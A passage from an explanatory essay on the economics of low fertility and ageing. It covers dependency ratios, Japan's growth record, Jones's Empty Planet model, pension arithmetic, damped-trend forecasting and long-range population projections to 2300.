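| The same, if older people work at Japan's rate by 2050 | 0.30 | 0.47 | +55% |
| Old people per younger adult, if old age starts at 65 now and 70 in 2050 | 0.25 | 0.36 | +40% |
| Old people per younger adult, if old age starts when the average person has 15 years left | 0.16 | 0.24 | +52% |
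| Everyone without work, including children, per worker | 0.96 | 1.21 | +25% |

The row about remaining life expectancy uses an idea from the demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov. They argued that a 70-year-old who can expect to live 15 more years is about as old, for many purposes, as a 65-year-old with the same prospects was decades ago. In the example, the threshold for old age moves from 70 now to 74 in 2050, so the number of old people rises from 118 to 174. This approach doesn't measure whether 73-year-olds can work. American life expectancy at birth rose from 70 years in 1960 to 78.4 in 2023 (Kearney and Pardue 2026, introduction to *Demographic Headwinds*), but part of that rise came from fewer deaths among the young, which doesn't lengthen retirement for those who reach it.

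In the last row, the burden rises by only a quarter because there are fewer children to support. If older people also worked at Japan's rate, it would rise by 6 percent. This burden is the best measure of how many people each worker's output has to feed and house. It is a poor guide to pension budgets, because parents pay much of the cost of children while governments pay most pensions, so the money couples save by not having children doesn't go into the pension fund.

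So the usual ratio roughly doubles. A pension system that keeps its present rules would face that full change, but the doubling greatly exaggerates the change in overall living standards.

### Japan's thirty years

Japan is the best test so far, since its working-age population has been falling since the 1990s. Journalists and economists have often treated it as an example of economic failure. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compared Japan's output per person aged 15 to 64 with that of other rich countries.

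| Yearly growth, 1991 to 2019 | Japan | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.83% | 2.58% | 0.70% |
| Output per person | 0.76% | 1.63% | 0.52% |
| Output per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% | 0.79% |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% | 0.71% |
| Number of working-age adults | −0.54% | +0.91% | −0.08% |

Most of the gap between Japan's and America's growth in total output disappears when output is measured per working-age adult. From 1998 to 2019, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 percent, slightly more than America's 29.5 percent. To match American growth in total output, Japan would have needed output per working-age adult to grow by 3.12 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a country that was already rich. Italy did far worse than Japan even though its number of working-age adults barely changed, so a rich country can grow slowly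 without a shrinking workforce.

Older workers don't explain Japan's result either. The participation rate of older people in Japan was the same in 2019 as in 1991, while in America it nearly doubled, which should have made the American figures look better.

In the same table, output per person grew by 0.63 percentage points a year less than output per working-age adult, because ageing reduced the working-age share of the population. Over 28 years, that left the average Japanese person with about 16 percent less output than if the share had stayed the same. Output per person still rose by about 24 percent.

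At *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2024), a Hoover Institution seminar on the research, the economist John Cochrane said that different questions need different measures. Output per working-age adult is a good measure of how well an economy uses its workers. Output per person is closer to what people have to live on, and total output determines whether a government can carry its debts. Fernández-Villaverde agreed and said that Japan's falling population is a real problem for its public debt. Japan's record is therefore strong evidence against predictions of economic collapse, but much weaker evidence against predictions of a fiscal squeeze.

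### Does ageing make workers less productive?

Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues assumed that population ageing does not affect how fast technology improves. If ageing makes each worker less productive, their calculation leaves out part of the harm.

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2022), in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, looked for this effect in American states between 1980 and 2010. They used each state's age structure from 10 to 40 years earlier, along with national survival rates, to calculate how old the state would have become if nobody had moved for economic reasons. They did this because young workers leave states with failing economies, so a weak economy can cause ageing, which would make a simple comparison of old and young states misleading. They then compared growth in states predicted to age quickly with growth in the others.

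When the share of adults aged 60 and over in a US state rose by a tenth, for example from 24 to 26.4 percent, output per person fell by 5.5 percent relative to other states. A third of that came from fewer people working and the rest from lower output per hour. Wages fell for younger workers too. Maestas and colleagues calculate that ageing reduced US growth by 0.3 percentage points a year over those three decades.

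This is probably the best evidence that ageing does more damage than the loss of workers alone would cause, but projecting it forward is risky. The estimated loss for 2010 to 2020, when the older share rose much faster than in the years studied, is 1.2 percentage points of growth a year. American output per person grew by roughly 1.6 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic, so without ageing it would have had to grow by nearly 3 percent, far above its usual rate. An effect measured on modest changes may not grow in proportion to large ones. Comparing states also leaves out nationwide responses, such as changes in federal policy.

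Firms can also replace missing workers with machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that countries whose workforces aged faster installed more industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, about half the average increase over the period. Ageing alone explains about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

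The link between ageing and robot use holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo predict ageing from past birth rates, so robots are unlikely to have caused the ageing by driving workers abroad. Ageing did not have the same effect on the use of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which supports their explanation that firms were replacing middle-aged factory workers, who had become scarce and expensive. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers, South Korea had 19.7 and the United States had 8.4.

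Automation is thus a corrective feedback like the one copper prices produce. It works through wages and does not require births to recover. However, the researchers found the effect in industry but not in services, and an ageing country needs many nurses and carers. Their data end long before today's AI systems, which do office work. In the industries that are easiest to automate, productivity rose but workers' share of income fell. A pension system that depends on payroll taxes benefits less from a robot than from a worker, unless the government also taxes the robot's owner.

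*Demographics and Automation* can be reconciled with the study of American states because robots can offset part of the loss from ageing, and the United States has had relatively few of them. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development estimated the mechanical part of that loss by comparing a future in which the working-age share of the population falls as projected with one in which it stays at its 2023 level. The Economics Observatory reports that ageing would reduce annual growth per person in advanced economies by 0.46 percentage points from 2024 to 2050. If growth would otherwise be 1.5 percent a year, the average person would be about 31 percent richer by 2050 instead of 47 percent.

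### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The deepest argument for harm concerns the size of the population more than its age. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens in standard theories of growth if the number of people keeps falling. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Living standards rise in the long run because people discover better ways of doing things. Millions of people can use the same discovery at once, so it doesn't run out when more of them use it.
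2. Discoveries come from people, so the growth of knowledge depends on how many people there are.
3. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, the growth of knowledge slows at that rate too.
4. Each year's gain is then smaller than the last, and all future gains add up to a limited total.

Living standards level off, and the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. In the simplest version, the final level is

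final income ÷ today's income = e^(*g* ÷ *η*)

where *g* is today's growth rate and *η* is the yearly rate of population decline. If both are 1 percent, income per person ends up at about 2.7 times its present level. But discoveries seem to be getting harder to make, and when Jones allows for that, income ends only 60 to 90 percent above today's. The table applies both versions of the model to different rates of decline, with growth starting at 1 percent a year.

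| Yearly fall in population | Years for population to halve | Final income if discoveries get no harder | Final income if they get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 69 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

If the world's fertility rate stayed at 1.4 permanently, its population would eventually shrink by about 1.3 percent a year. Moldova has lost about 1 percent of its people a year since 2000, faster than any other country.

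Nobody in this model becomes poorer than people are today. Hansen's 1938 forecast also linked slower population growth to stagnation, but he feared mass unemployment, while Jones describes people who stay comfortable and stop getting richer. Discussing the paper in slides with the same title, the Yale economist Sam Kortum (2022) wrote, "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". Jones shows that living standards would decline if people also forgot what earlier generations knew, as some past civilisations did.

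If population falls by half a percent a year and discoveries get harder to make, income takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level. Growth would fade so gradually that no generation would notice a crisis.

More worryingly, in Jones's model a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. If it acts early enough, it can return to endless growth, but once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the empty planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that one more person adds almost nothing to the total. A society that acts when growth is still 0.25 percent can escape, so the deadline is a long way off, though the exact threshold should not be taken literally.

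The Empty Planet result depends on several assumptions, including that the number of researchers is proportional to the population. Only a small minority of people do research, so their share can rise a long way. If it rose from one person in 500 to one in 100, that would offset a population decline of 1 percent a year for about 160 years. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blogger's guide to the economist's work, quotes another paper on "new Einsteins", the talented people whom poverty in China and India and barriers against women have kept out of research. This pool of talent is large but finite, so drawing on it can delay the slowdown but not prevent it.

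The argument also assumes that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is that of all the countries that produce them. Japan can shrink for decades and still use discoveries from elsewhere. The argument therefore gives little support to forecasts of stagnation in one shrinking country while the world's population is still growing.

The model also assumes, like the freeze-rate forecast, that the decline continues at a constant rate forever. If the population instead stays constant, however small, living standards in these models keep rising, though more and more slowly. A population that fell to two billion and stayed there would therefore avoid the harm that comes from endless shrinking, but it would probably still be poorer than a larger one. The Economics Observatory cites research by Eden and Kuruc suggesting that a world that settles at a smaller population will have lower incomes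 per person, because fewer people are producing ideas.

In this model, also, only people make discoveries. Jones writes that the results "are not a forecast", and that automation and artificial intelligence might raise the output of ideas enough for growth to continue in a shrinking population. Growth would then depend on the combined number of human and machine researchers, which could rise while the number of people fell. AI systems have since started to produce new results in mathematics. It is unknown how much they will speed up fields that depend on slow experiments, and some people think advanced AI makes the economy of 2100 impossible to forecast.

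### The case for fewer births

Marois and Lutz argue that the harm is avoidable and that low fertility can even be good for an economy. As IIASA summarises their case, replacement fertility is an artificial target. A rate of 2.1 keeps a population constant only if death rates stop falling, and a constant population doesn't make anyone better off. Education, employment and productivity matter more. Parents and governments with fewer children to provide for can spend more on each, and better-educated workers can make up for a smaller workforce.

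Fewer births reduce the burden on workers for the next few decades. If a child isn't born in 2026, the economy saves the expense of raising and educating that child until the mid-2040s. It then lacks a worker until about 2090, and after that it has one pensioner fewer. The early savings are certain, but they offset the later shortage of workers only if someone invests them. Raising births brings the expense first and the extra workers later, so a baby boom now would worsen the strain on workers in the 2030s.

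*Fertility in High-Income Countries* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2023) builds the argument about education into a growth model. It replaces the number of researchers with the total stock of skills, which is the number of workers multiplied by the skills of each. If each generation is three quarters the size of the last but each worker has 1.5 times the skills, the total rises by an eighth. When couples in the model come to care less about how many children they have, they have fewer and educate them better, and economic growth speeds up. Across countries, too, lower fertility has tended to go with faster growth.

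But the result depends on why births fell. In the same model, if they fell because children take up more of their parents' time, the loss of workers and the gain in skills cancel exactly, and growth doesn't change. The model also assumes that each generation multiplies its parents' skills by the same factor forever. Like Jones's endless decline, this is an extrapolation, and such growth in skills seems hard to sustain once most people already spend twenty years in education. Bloom and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which better education makes up for only part of the loss of workers.

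How low fertility goes matters at least as much as whether it is below replacement. If everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, a population of constant size has 0.44 retired people per worker. The table shows how this ratio changes if fertility stays below replacement for good, and how long people would have to work to bring it back to 0.44.

| Lasting fertility rate | Retired people per worker | Retirement age that restores 0.44 |
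|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.44 | 65 |
| 1.7 | 0.56 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 75 |

Some countries are already introducing reforms that extend working life by three years, but a ten-year extension would change people's lives much more, and many could not manage it.

Many of the optimists have the milder case in mind. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argues in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025) that low fertility doesn't necessarily lead to stagnation. Scientific American reports that scientists see benefits in fertility that is "low, but not too low". In *There is no optimal population size*, Umapathi and Gailey (2025) put education and health ahead of any target for population size, but still think that rebounds in fertility will be essential. Lutz says that no single level of fertility guarantees prosperity. The arithmetic supports him for a range of fertility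 rates, but not for South Korea's present rate sustained over several generations.

A smaller population may also put less pressure on land, water and wildlife. But the decline will come far too late to affect greenhouse gas emissions much in the near term, according to the Economics Observatory.

### What adjustment prevents and what it moves

Bloom and colleagues conclude that good policy can mitigate most of the economic damage from low fertility. They recommend later retirement, better education and health, more research, childcare that lets parents work, and immigration. Some of these measures raise output and so prevent part of the harm, while others only change who bears the loss. Forecasters and optimists often fail to distinguish between the two.

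Pensions show the difference most clearly. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay today's pensions, so

contribution rate = (pension ÷ wage) × (retired people ÷ workers)

If pensions are 40 percent of the average wage and there are 0.30 retired people per worker, workers have to contribute 12 percent of their wages. At 0.60 retired people per worker, as in the 2050 column of the first table, keeping pensions at 40 percent raises the contribution to 24 percent. If the contribution stays at 12 percent, pensions fall to 20 percent of the average wage. In the next table, wages start at 100 and grow by 1 percent a year for 25 years, to 128.

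| | Now | 2050, no ageing | 2050, workers pay | 2050, pensioners pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay after contributions | 88 | 113 | 97 | 113 |
| Pension | 40 | 51 | 51 | 26 |

If workers cover the cost, both groups are better off than they are now, although workers' pay rises by 11 percent instead of 28. If pensioners cover it, they are much poorer than pensioners today. The economy produces the same amount either way. Someone who forecasts that pensions will collapse has assumed the outcome in the last column, and someone who says that growth will solve the problem has assumed the outcome in the third.

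Wage growth makes the choice easier. If wages grow by less than about 0.6 percent a year, workers who had to pay the whole bill would take home less in 2050 than they do now. Between 1991 and 2019, output per hour grew about twice that fast in Japan, but only slightly faster than 0.6 percent a year in Italy. If ageing slows productivity growth as much as the American study suggests, more countries will be near that threshold.

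People who retire later produce more, which is a real gain, but they also give up years of leisure, a loss that is not included in measures of output. Some people lose more than others. An office worker in good health may be glad to stay until 70, while a roofer with a damaged back may lose most of a retirement. Bloom and colleagues warn that an unhealthy population may be unable to work longer, so spending on health has to come first.

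Immigration helps the country that receives the workers and usually the workers themselves, but it moves the labour shortage to the countries they leave. That matters more as low fertility spreads to poorer countries, which may age before they have the wealth or tax systems to support large numbers of pensioners. The Economics Observatory reports that in many economies, raising births, immigration or employment alone would not be enough to offset the drag on growth over the next generation.

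A few losses depend on a population's total size, and higher income per person doesn't remove them. A government that borrowed from a large population has to repay from a smaller one, unless inflation or growth reduces the debt. Military power also depends partly on population. Bloom and colleagues mention that some historians blame France's low birth rate for its defeat by Prussia in 1871. But that kind of harm is relative, because neither country would have gained on the other if both had shrunk at the same rate.

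Regional depopulation is the hardest loss to see in national figures. A shrinking country loses people unevenly. Young people, especially educated young women, move to the cities, and the places they leave lose taxpayers, then schools and bus routes, and then more young people. Those who leave may do well, but those who stay own houses that nobody wants to buy, and a national government can compensate them only by taxing someone else. The region's total fertility rate may not reveal this decline. It covers only the women who remain, so it can hold steady, or even rise, while the number of children in a village falls to zero.

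## Which kinds of trend can be extended, and for how long?

Forecasters also extend trends in sales, prices, incomes and life expectancy. Those fields have far more forecasts whose outcomes are now known than birth rates do, but nearly all of these forecasts covered only a few years. In the few series long enough to test an extrapolation over fifty years or more, some extrapolations held and others failed.

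### Trends that fade

In the 1980s Everette Gardner directed a US Navy office that forecast demand for spare parts. Extending recent trends in a straight line kept overestimating demand, which would have left the Navy with absurdly large stocks. With the statistician Ed McKenzie he developed the damped trend, a forecast in which the projected change shrinks with each step:

forecast *h* steps ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × current trend

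Here φ is a number between 0 and 1, and forecasters usually choose the value that would have predicted the past best. The forecast is a straight line if φ is 1 and stays at the latest level if φ is 0, as the freeze-rate forecast does with birth rates. Any value in between gives a curve that flattens out, and the total change never exceeds φ ÷ (1 − φ) times the current trend's change per step. With φ at 0.9, the limit is nine times that change.

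The table applies this to a country whose fertility rate is 1.4 and falling by 0.03 a year.

| Years ahead | Straight line (φ = 1) | φ = 0.97 | φ = 0.9 | Level held (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| 50 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Eventually | impossible | 0.43 | 1.13 | 1.40 |

A fairly small change in the damping parameter φ, from 0.9 to 0.97, makes a large difference after fifty years. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, suggests a way to interpret φ. If a series consists of stretches with a constant trend, and each stretch ends at a random moment, then a trend lasts φ ÷ (1 − φ) periods on average. When φ is 0.5, the average is one period, and Gardner thinks it would be foolish to extrapolate at all.

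The evidence for damping comes largely from the M-competitions, forecasting contests begun by Spyros Makridakis. Organisers hold back the latest values of many data series and compare them with each method's forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared damped and straight-line trends on the 1,001 series from the first contest. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3 percent with damping and 8.7 percent with straight lines. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7 percent with damping and 24.8 percent with straight lines. Median errors differed much less, so the gain came mainly from avoiding the worst overshoots.

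Damping has done well in later contests too. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted their method to the 3,003 series of the third competition and found that some damping gave the best fit in 84 percent of them, or 70 percent with different starting values. In the fourth, with 100,000 series, most of the best entries combined several methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice*. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put "dampen trends" first among the lessons of the fourth competition. They also showed that the Theta method, which won the third, owed much of its success to halving the trend. The two most recent contests are of little use for judging long trends, because the fifth used retail sales (*M5 accuracy competition*,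 2021) and the sixth covered 100 financial assets (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2025, *The M6 forecasting competition*).

None of this evidence covers anything close to a century. The forecasts eighteen steps ahead used monthly data, so they covered only a year and a half. Forecasts of yearly data went six years ahead, and in a smaller sample of 20 yearly series damping made almost no difference. Gardner and McKenzie thought that forecasting more than about twelve steps ahead was perhaps too much to ask of any such method. The contests show that straight lines tend to overshoot within a few years, but they don't show how strongly to damp a trend over a hundred years.

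A forecaster also has to decide which series to damp. If a population is falling by 1 percent a year and φ is 0.9, damping that fall directly gives a forecast in which the population loses about 9 percent more and then stabilises. If the forecaster instead damps the fall in fertility, fertility settles at a low constant rate and the population shrinks indefinitely. Damping fertility makes more sense, because damping the population total ignores the age structure. So the finding that trends usually fade is not evidence that population decline will fade.

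### When damping is a mistake

Damping every trend is also risky. One method in the first M-competition did this and made some extremely large errors because a few trends continued.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, reviewed eight studies in which damping cut errors by 12 percent on average. They recommend damping when a series is unstable, when the trend contradicts what experts know about its causes, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, or when recent and long-term trends point in different directions. They would not damp a steady trend whose causes are likely to persist, such as Moore's Law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years.

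They also advise using the longest relevant record. Their example is an extrapolation model that predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from thirty years.

Gardner has reservations about several of these rules. He points out that long trends do end, and that the end of a trend looks at first like a short-term departure from it. South Korea's births have been rising for more than two years after decades of decline. It is reasonable to forecast that this rise will fade and the long-term fall will resume, but Dudley Kirk made much the same forecast in 1942, when he described the start of the baby boom as temporary.

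### Trends that lasted

Life expectancy is the best-known example of a demographic trend that continued past the limits experts had predicted. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months per year for 160 years, or about 40 years in total. In 1928 one expert put the maximum below 65, at a level New Zealand had already passed. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* finds that, on average, life expectancy exceeded such limits within five years of their publication.

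Critics who expected the rise in record life expectancy to slow were too early, but it has since slowed. Japanese women held the record in 2000, at 84.6 years. Another 24 years at the old pace of about three months a year would have taken the record past 90, but Japanese women's life expectancy in 2024 was about 87. A French reassessment, *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, had argued that the pace was never really constant. It was faster while medicine and sanitation were reducing deaths from infectious diseases and slower when progress came from treating heart disease.

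Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied the average lifespan of people born in the same year in 23 rich countries. This measure rises faster than the record life expectancy calculated from each year's death rates, because each generation also benefits from medical progress during its lifetime. Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, the best national figure rose by 0.46 years per birth year. At that rate, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods gave smaller gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years for later generations, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent, and none predicted an average lifespan of 100 for any generation born by 2000.

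More than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from smaller improvements in survival among children under five. In Switzerland, better survival at those ages added 0.24 years to life expectancy per birth year among people born before 1939, but only 0.07 afterwards, because infant deaths had already fallen so far that there was little left to gain. This part of the slowdown doesn't depend on any forecast, because everyone in the study has already passed those ages.

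The size of the slowdown is less certain. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose survival is known, and some were too pessimistic. The widely used Lee–Carter method was off by 2.4 years. For comparison, the gap between its forecast and the old trend for the next twenty birth years was 3.0 years. Other methods did much better, and one was off by less than half a year. They also found that there would still be a slowdown if survival improved twice as much as projected.

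Income per head in the United States has been steadier over a similar period, growing by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. Jones, whose Empty Planet model ties growth to population, pointed out in 1995 that a forecaster in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to the previous half-century and extended it would have been only about 5 percent wrong about income per head in 1987, despite the Depression and the Second World War.

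The United States is famous for its steady growth partly because that growth continued, which makes its record less reassuring as a guide to other trends. Argentina was about as rich per head as France and Germany in 1913, and extending its growth trend from then would have failed badly. Jones has also argued that most American growth in the second half of the twentieth century came from longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research. Neither can rise forever, so even very smooth growth may depend on causes that are running out.

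Some technologies have followed steady trends too. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016) used cost records for 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies. Solar panels, for example, had become about 10 percent cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond tested how well these trends could be extended by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then. The forecasts were useful and had realistic error ranges, but they covered years and decades, not centuries.

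### Fast growth that slowed

Forecasts of national economies have often gone wrong by extending the trend of a few exceptional decades. In 1961 Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, then the most widely used in America, suggested that Soviet national income might overtake that of the United States by 1984 and probably would by 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, but the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991.

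Japan's economy grew by about 10 percent a year in the 1960s, and the futurist Herman Kahn wrote in 1970 that its output might match America's by around 2000. In 2000, Japan's output was about half of America's at market exchange rates, and its growth had been weak for a decade.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argued that such disappointments are normal. A country that grows unusually fast in one decade usually grows at a more ordinary rate in the next, because part of its success came from good luck or from one-off changes, such as moving farmers into factories. This is regression to the mean. In symbols:

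expected growth next decade = average + *r* × (growth this decade − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between one decade's growth and the next. Earlier work by the same economists and two colleagues put it between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. If average growth is 2 percent a year and *r* is 0.3, a country growing by 8 percent a year should expect to grow by 3.8 percent a year in the next decade. Its income would then rise by about 45 percent, compared with 116 percent if the 8 percent trend continued.

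The formula is right on average but can be badly wrong about a single country. China, the main exception, grew by more than 6 percent a year for over three decades, and a forecast made for it with the formula in 1990 would have been far too low.

Regression to the mean is a reason to expect an unusually steep fall in birth rates, like South Korea's before 2023, to become less steep. It does not imply that the rate itself will climb back to 2.1, because 2.1 is not the average around which countries' birth rates have been varying. That average has been falling for half a century.

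### Why errors grow with distance

The simplest model of growing error is a random walk, a series in which each year's change includes a random shock that later years don't undo. Suppose income grows by some average percentage each year, plus or minus a shock of typically 3 percentage points. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error after *h* years is 3 × √*h* percent, or about 9 percent after 10 years and 30 percent after 100.

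This assumes that the forecaster knows the true average growth rate. In practice he or she estimates it from a record of *n* years, and a mistake in the average repeats itself every year. Counting both sources of error gives

typical error = *σ* × √(*h* + *h*² ÷ *n*)

where *σ* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The table uses a shock of 3 points and a record of 50 years. (The errors are in logarithms, so the larger percentages are approximate.)

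| Years ahead | Error from shocks alone | Error with the average estimated | 95% of outcomes lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 1.2 times the forecast, up or down |
| 50 | 21% | 30% | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 30% | 52% | 2.8 times |
| 200 | 42% | 95% | 6.4 times |

The two parts are equal when *h* equals *n*. Up to that point most of the error comes from chance, but beyond it most comes from not knowing the trend well enough, and the error grows almost in proportion to *h*. This is why there is reason to distrust a forecast that extends over a longer period than its record covers, even if nothing about the world changes. Farmer and Lafond used a slightly more elaborate version of this formula, and the forecast errors for their 53 technologies grew about as it predicts.

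Castle and colleagues found that economic series have occasional large shocks, more often than a normal distribution predicts. The organisers of the fourth M-competition reported that its two most accurate methods were the first they knew of to get their 95 percent ranges right, while other methods had considerably underestimated the uncertainty. Those forecasts looked at most a few years ahead.

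Growth models built for the very long run give wide ranges for the same reasons. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, used 118 years of data for 113 countries to simulate the next hundred years. Pooling the countries narrowed the ranges, but they remained very wide. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, estimated that world growth per person would average 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Within one standard deviation either way, the average person in 2100 would be between 2.4 and 17 times as rich as in 2010, and about a third of outcomes would fall outside that range.

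Errors don't have to keep growing. If something pulls a series back towards a fixed level, old shocks fade and the range stops widening. Castle and colleagues give the standard formula:

typical error = *σ* × √(1 + *ρ*² + *ρ*⁴ + … + *ρ*^(2(*h*−1)))

where *ρ* is the share of a shock that survives into the following year. With *ρ* at 1, the series is a random walk, and the error after 75 years is 8.7 times the error after one. With *ρ* at 0.97, it is 4.1 times, and it hardly grows after that.

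The UN's model of low fertility has this second form, in which birth rates are pulled towards a long-run level. Its fairly narrow ranges for 2100 depend on that pull being real, which the evidence on birth rates leaves in doubt. Without it, the range of birth rates forecasters should allow for in 2100 might be about twice as wide, in both directions.

### Four questions to ask about a trend

The cases above suggest some questions for anyone who meets an extended trend.

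1. Does anyone know what drives it, and will that continue? Engineers can explain why mass production makes solar panels cheaper. Samuelson's readers had a growth rate, and the causes behind it were running down.
2. Is the record at least as long as the forecast? The 1929 forecast of American income went about 58 years ahead on 49 years of data, which is near the limit.
3. Is there a hard limit in the way? Deaths of young children can't fall below zero, and that alone bent a line that had lasted for generations.
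4. Does the trend set off responses that oppose it, as rising use of copper did? Where such responses are weak, as with groundwater, trends last longer.

These questions were drawn from cases whose outcomes are known, so they are bound to sort those cases well. They would not have sorted every case correctly at the time. A careful reader in 1928 could have agreed with the experts that life expectancy was close to a hard limit, and people probably see limits that don't exist about as often as they miss real ones.

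How long a trend in birth rates can be extended depends on whether the forecaster assumes a continued fall or a constant low rate. A continued fall soon runs into a hard limit, because the rate can't go below zero. A constant low rate has no such limit, and the responses that might raise it look weak. This is a reason to expect the low rate to persist, although nobody has firmly established what keeps it low.

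A general claim about fertility can have a much longer record behind it than a precise one. Fertility in England and Wales has been below replacement since 1973, and several other rich countries have similar records. If a forecast should reach no further ahead than its record reaches back, it is reasonable to expect fertility in these countries to stay below replacement into the 2070s. South Korea's rate has been under 1 only since 2018, so the same rule supports extending that level for less than a decade. Many of the most alarming projections use recent levels like this one, and a forecaster needs some other reason to expect such a level to last through the century.

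## Can a population forecast reach 2200 or 2300?

If a forecast should reach no further ahead than its data reach back, nobody can say much about fertility after the 2070s. Researchers have still projected the world's population to 2300 several times, partly for use in climate policy. Carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, and economists who put a price on that damage have to assume future emissions, which depend on how many people there will be. Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) had this use in mind in *Probabilistic population forecasting*.

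In the 1990s, the UN's long-range projections ended in 2150. The UN's *World Population to 2300* (2004) extended them to 2300, partly to give population time to stabilise in at least one scenario. That scenario assumes that fertility settles at about two children per woman, which gives a world population of around 9 billion in 2300. With a quarter of a child less per woman, the projection is 2.3 billion, and with a quarter of a child more, it is 36.4 billion.

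### Populations for 2200 and 2300

Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, objected that the UN's lowest fertility assumption, 1.85 children per woman, was well above what Europe had recorded for thirty years. They assumed that every region would reach a chosen fertility rate by 2030 or 2050 and then keep it. The table shows some of their projected populations, in billions, assuming life expectancy rises to 100.

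| Fertility rate | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.50 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.00 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 2.25 | 12.6 | 20.1 | 29.3 |
| 2.50 | 15.2 | 35.6 | 77.5 |

Longer lives make little difference. At 1.5 children per woman, the world has 2.9 billion people in 2200 if life expectancy rises to 120, and 2.3 billion if it rises to 90. An extra quarter of a child per woman doubles the figure. Basten and colleagues also held fertility in sub-Saharan Africa at 5, about its level at the time, which gave that region alone 355 billion people by 2200. They call this result impossible. It is clearly not a forecast, but it comes from the same method as the 40 million people in the top row.

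The more recent *Long-term population projections* follows the UN's central projection to 2100, then moves each country's fertility by 3 percent every five years until all countries reach a common level. If that level is 1.2, world population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and to 500 million in 2380. At 1.4 it reaches 1 billion in 2370. At 1.5 that takes until about 2400, according to the working-paper version of *Long-term population projections*. (The published version implies 2365, which must be a slip, since higher fertility can't bring the date forward.)

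In Basten and colleagues' scenario with a fertility rate of 1.25, the world's population falls to 1 billion around 2210, some 130 years earlier than in the newer projection at 1.2. The dates differ so much, despite similar long-run rates, because fertility reaches its low rate before 2050 in the first scenario, while the newer projection follows the UN's until 2100.

*Long-term population projections* also includes scenarios in which fertility recovers to replacement. If the recovery starts in 2125, population eventually settles at about 8 billion, roughly today's number. If it starts in 2175, after a period of low fertility, population could settle at between 2 and 4 billion. With fertility at 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 percent smaller, so a thirty-year delay makes it 19 percent smaller.

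That loss is permanent only if fertility never goes above replacement afterwards. About two generations at 2.3 children per woman would make up for thirty years of delay, and British women born in the 1930s averaged more than that.

Unlike either team, Raftery and Ševčíková attached probabilities to their projections. They extended the UN's statistical model and had a panel of demographers review the results. *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023), an article for the campaign group Population Connection, gives their median projection as 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The 95 percent range for 2300 is 2.3 to 25.8 billion. They started from the 2019 edition of the UN's projections, so newer data would probably lower all these figures.

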